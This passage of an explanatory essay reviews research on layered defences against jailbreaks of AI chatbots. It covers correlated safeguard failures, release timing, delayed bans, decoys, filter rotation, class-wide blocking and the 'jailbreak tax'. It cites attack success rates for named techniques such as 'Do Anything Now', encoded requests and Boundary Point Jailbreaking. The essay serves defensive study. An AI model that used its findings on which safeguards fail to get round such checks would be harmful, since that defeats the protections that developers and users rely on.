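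Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), who give this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for such correlations among seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an older and weakly protected model. They attacked each safeguard separately and noted which harmful requests got through. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard added also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the study can't show that the safeguards share a weakness. It also gives no support for assuming that their failures are independent.

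Adding up layers can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Against the main attacker in that study, a filter trained to recognize harmful content cut attack success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second type of attacker got past that filter 19% of the time. Together, the safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% suggested by measuring them separately.

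Layers of defence seem to help more when they work in different ways. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) added defences to a small Qwen model in stages. With one change to how the model received requests, 20.3% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. A second such change lowered this to 18.3%, and having the model check its own answer lowered it to 9.7%. However, when an attacker could make ten attempts per request, the full defence failed on 45.0% of requests, compared with 74.3% for the unprotected model.

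They also report that 73% of the requests that got past the first change got past the second. That is only about 13 percentage points more than would be expected if the two failures were unrelated, because the second change failed on 60% of all requests.

Anthropic's probe is more promising to pair with a filter because it uses different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an ordinary filter's than two ordinary filters' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a filter worked better than combining two filters. Ordinary program code differs even more from a language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found that a check in code was the only defence that held, while leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each leaked every secret they were supposed to keep.

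### Releasing fixes together or one by one

A developer with several new safeguards can release each one when it is ready or wait and release them all together. Releasing them one at a time gives attackers the easier version of the problem, which takes 300 tries. They beat the first safeguard, keep the method that worked, and face only one new obstacle when the developer releases the second. Tuberculosis drugs fail in much the same way when doctors add them one by one.

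Releasing safeguards together helps only if attackers can't tell them apart afterwards. If each has its own refusal message, the attacker starts later but needs the same number of tries, about 300.

Holding fixes for a combined release also leaves known holes open. If three fixes become ready a month apart, the first hole stays open for two extra months and the second for one. That delay is hard to justify when people are already using a dangerous jailbreak, but it makes more sense for extra layers that don't address any attack in current use. A combined release also makes side effects harder to trace, because a rise in over-refusal could come from any of the fixes, so the developer would need to test each one separately before release.

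No published study seems to compare adding AI safeguards all at once with adding them one at a time. One could test this by giving one group of red-teamers three safeguards at once, giving another group the same three a week apart, and counting the hours each group needs to get past all three.

### What remains of the refuge

A refuge on a farm works mainly because resistant insects mate with susceptible ones, and attackers have nothing equivalent. Having thousands of beginners on the same chatbot doesn't weaken a skilled attacker's jailbreak, and the jailbreak works just as well when a beginner copies it. Leaving some users without safeguards would only give attackers an easier target.

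A refuge also slows resistance, though much less, by exposing fewer insects to selection. Something similar could apply to attackers, because people who can get what they need legitimately have less reason to look for a jailbreak. Giving vetted security researchers access to a less restricted model, as Anthropic does, might therefore lead some skilled people to stop looking. The risk is that the wrong person passes vetting. Nobody has measured whether such programmes reduce the number of new jailbreaks.

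A more useful counterpart is to keep some *tests* out of training, so that the developer can see whether retraining has helped against unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tested their probes and filters on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Excluding all of a red-teamer's work is stricter than excluding a random sample of conversations, because one person's attacks tend to resemble one another.

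The drawback of this practice is that the developer knowingly leaves some attacks out of training. A held-out test also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of a filter each miss 10% of attacks, and the developer tries all ten on the same 100 held-out attacks. By luck alone, the best will appear to miss only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues took a small risk of this kind when they used their test data to choose how much weight to give the probe and the filter. Equal weights did almost as well, so using the test data this way probably made little difference.

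Held-out tests let the developer keep seeing failures, but they don't slow attackers down. They differ in this way from a refuge, which preserves insects that the treatment can still kill.

### Keeping attackers uncertain

Some online games wait after identifying cheaters, then ban them in large groups. The people who write cheating software then can't easily tell which version was detected, or when. An AI company could similarly record suspicious accounts and close them together later. Attackers would lose the quick feedback that makes repeated attempts effective.

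But delaying bans gives attackers time to use what they have found. In a game, this spoils some matches. Instructions for a weapon can't be taken back, so delayed bans suit only less serious misuse, or cases where another safeguard has already blocked the answer. Attackers can also open many accounts and try a different method on each, so they are limited by money rather than time. There seems to be no published test of banning jailbreakers in waves.

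A chatbot could also conceal the block itself. *HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes giving suspected attackers vague replies that waste their time, while other users get normal service. Decoy answers might work well against someone who can't judge whether technical instructions are correct, but an expert would be harder to fool. Decoys also do more harm than refusals when the system wrongly suspects someone. A chemistry student knows to look elsewhere after a refusal but may believe a deliberately useless answer.

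The limited evidence suggests that hiding replies does little on its own. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their test with an attacker that saw none of the model's replies and learned only whether each attempt had failed. It got past the layered defence on 41 of 100 requests, compared with 48 for an attacker that could read the replies, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the attacker's advantage came from having ten attempts. This doesn't contradict the advice to hide which layer blocked a request, because the attacker was not trying to beat the layers separately. But it suggests that limiting attempts may matter more than making refusals uninformative.

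### Rotation and randomness

Rotating pesticides can help when unused resistance becomes rarer, but a saved jailbreak works as well as ever when the old filter returns.

Suppose a company has three filters and a jailbreak beats only one of them. If the company picks a filter at random for each request, the jailbreak works a third of the time, and the attacker needs about three tries. If all three filters check every request, the jailbreak never works. Picking at random would make sense only if running all three cost too much or caused too many false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, picking one at random also blocks 1%, while running all three could block up to 3%.

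A developer can also build the randomness into a defence. One of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested makes several copies of a request, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a vote on the results. It reduced the main attacker's success rate only from 74% to 65%. On Llama 2 7B, a better-protected model, it gave no benefit when they tested it on identical inputs.

Replacing a model or filter with a new one is more promising than returning to an old one, because many attacks depend on details of their target. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model and replayed each one once on a Llama model with the same defence, and only 7% worked. The one serious breach of Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, so a search that long would never finish if a new filter forced attackers to start again every day.

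Replacing filters regularly may not set attackers back much, because a retrained filter may resemble the old one closely enough for most of an attacker's work to carry over. The transferred attack in *STACK* succeeded 33% of the time, which shows that attacks can work on filters they were not developed against. Frequent replacement would also leave little time to check each new filter for new failures. The hospital trials of antibiotic rotation found no clear benefit from rotating on a schedule, and nobody has run a comparable trial with AI filters.

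### Blocking a whole class of attacks

A high dose of toxin in a Bt crop makes partial resistance useless to an insect. A safeguard could have a similar effect by blocking both the attacks that succeed and those that come close. Automated attackers that revise their most promising failures have less information to guide them if every near miss gets the same refusal.

Developers have already blocked at least one class of attacks this way. Luo and Han tested old jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. With five tries per request, one of these jailbreaks, "Do Anything Now", succeeded on none of 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o and on 1% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Asking directly for the same content succeeded on 7% and 5%. The jailbreak therefore made success less likely, perhaps because safety training had taught the models to recognize such characters.

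Other classes of attack still worked. The best method for disguising a request as something else succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, though it had 36 tries per request. *Rapid Response* shows that a filter can learn to stop a family of attacks from a single example, but someone has to find that example first.

The main limit on a stronger dose is harm to ordinary users. Fable 5's safety margin is an example of a stronger dose, and it blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Bayoumi and colleagues showed in experiments how quickly this harm can grow. For each of three defences on the Qwen model, they compared the reduction in attack success with the increase in over-refusal.

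| Defence | Fall in attack success | Rise in harmless prompts refused | Fall per point of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 14.0 points | 1.2 points | 11.7 |
| Marking the request as data, not instructions | 17.6 points | 2.8 points | 6.3 |
| Both, with a check on the answer | 29.3 points | 10.0 points | 2.9 |

The harmless prompts in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The pattern may also be partly avoidable, because the check on the answer provided most of the extra protection, while most of the wrong refusals came from the changes to the request. A developer can sometimes get a stronger defence by choosing a better layer instead of making every layer stricter.

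### The shrinking jailbreak tax

Rotation and adaptive cancer therapy both work best when resistance is costly. For a jailbreak, the nearest thing to a fitness cost is a worse answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this cost as the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

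If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken copy gets 60%, the tax is 25%. The calculation includes only questions the jailbroken model answers.

Instructions for a bomb are hard to check for correctness, so Nikolić and colleagues made models treat harmless subjects as forbidden. They trained or instructed some models to refuse maths and biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school maths problems to involve things like bombs, so the model's own safety training made it refuse them. They also used a version with unicorns to check that the strange wording wasn't causing mistakes. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct.

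The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Jailbreaks that rewrote the question tended to reduce accuracy the most. Jailbreaks that worked more often did not consistently cause larger or smaller losses, and larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models when they tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Averaged over all jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

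Many of these jailbreaks hide the request in a code, and stronger models were better at decoding it. That may explain why the two studies disagree, since a more capable model can decode a question but can't recover information that a rewrite has removed. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and most of their jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. But the strongest one that still does, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Versions that evaded the filter better did no more damage to the answers.

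As models improve, one of the better arguments for patching gets weaker. The argument is that even if attackers always find another jailbreak, each patch might force them to use a more complicated one that gives worse answers. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text tended to have a higher "jailbreak tax", meaning a larger drop in answer quality. But complicated jailbreaks reduce answer quality less in better models, and the best automated attacks already avoid most of the drop. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

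Rotation and adaptive therapy would not transfer well even if the jailbreak tax were high, because an unused jailbreak puts an attacker at no disadvantage.

The tax could still matter in long tasks, where small losses add up. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The model completes the procedure 36% of the time. A 2% tax on each step lowers this to about 24%, and a 7.7% tax lowers it to about 7%. An agent that can notice and correct its own mistakes would lose less. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average.
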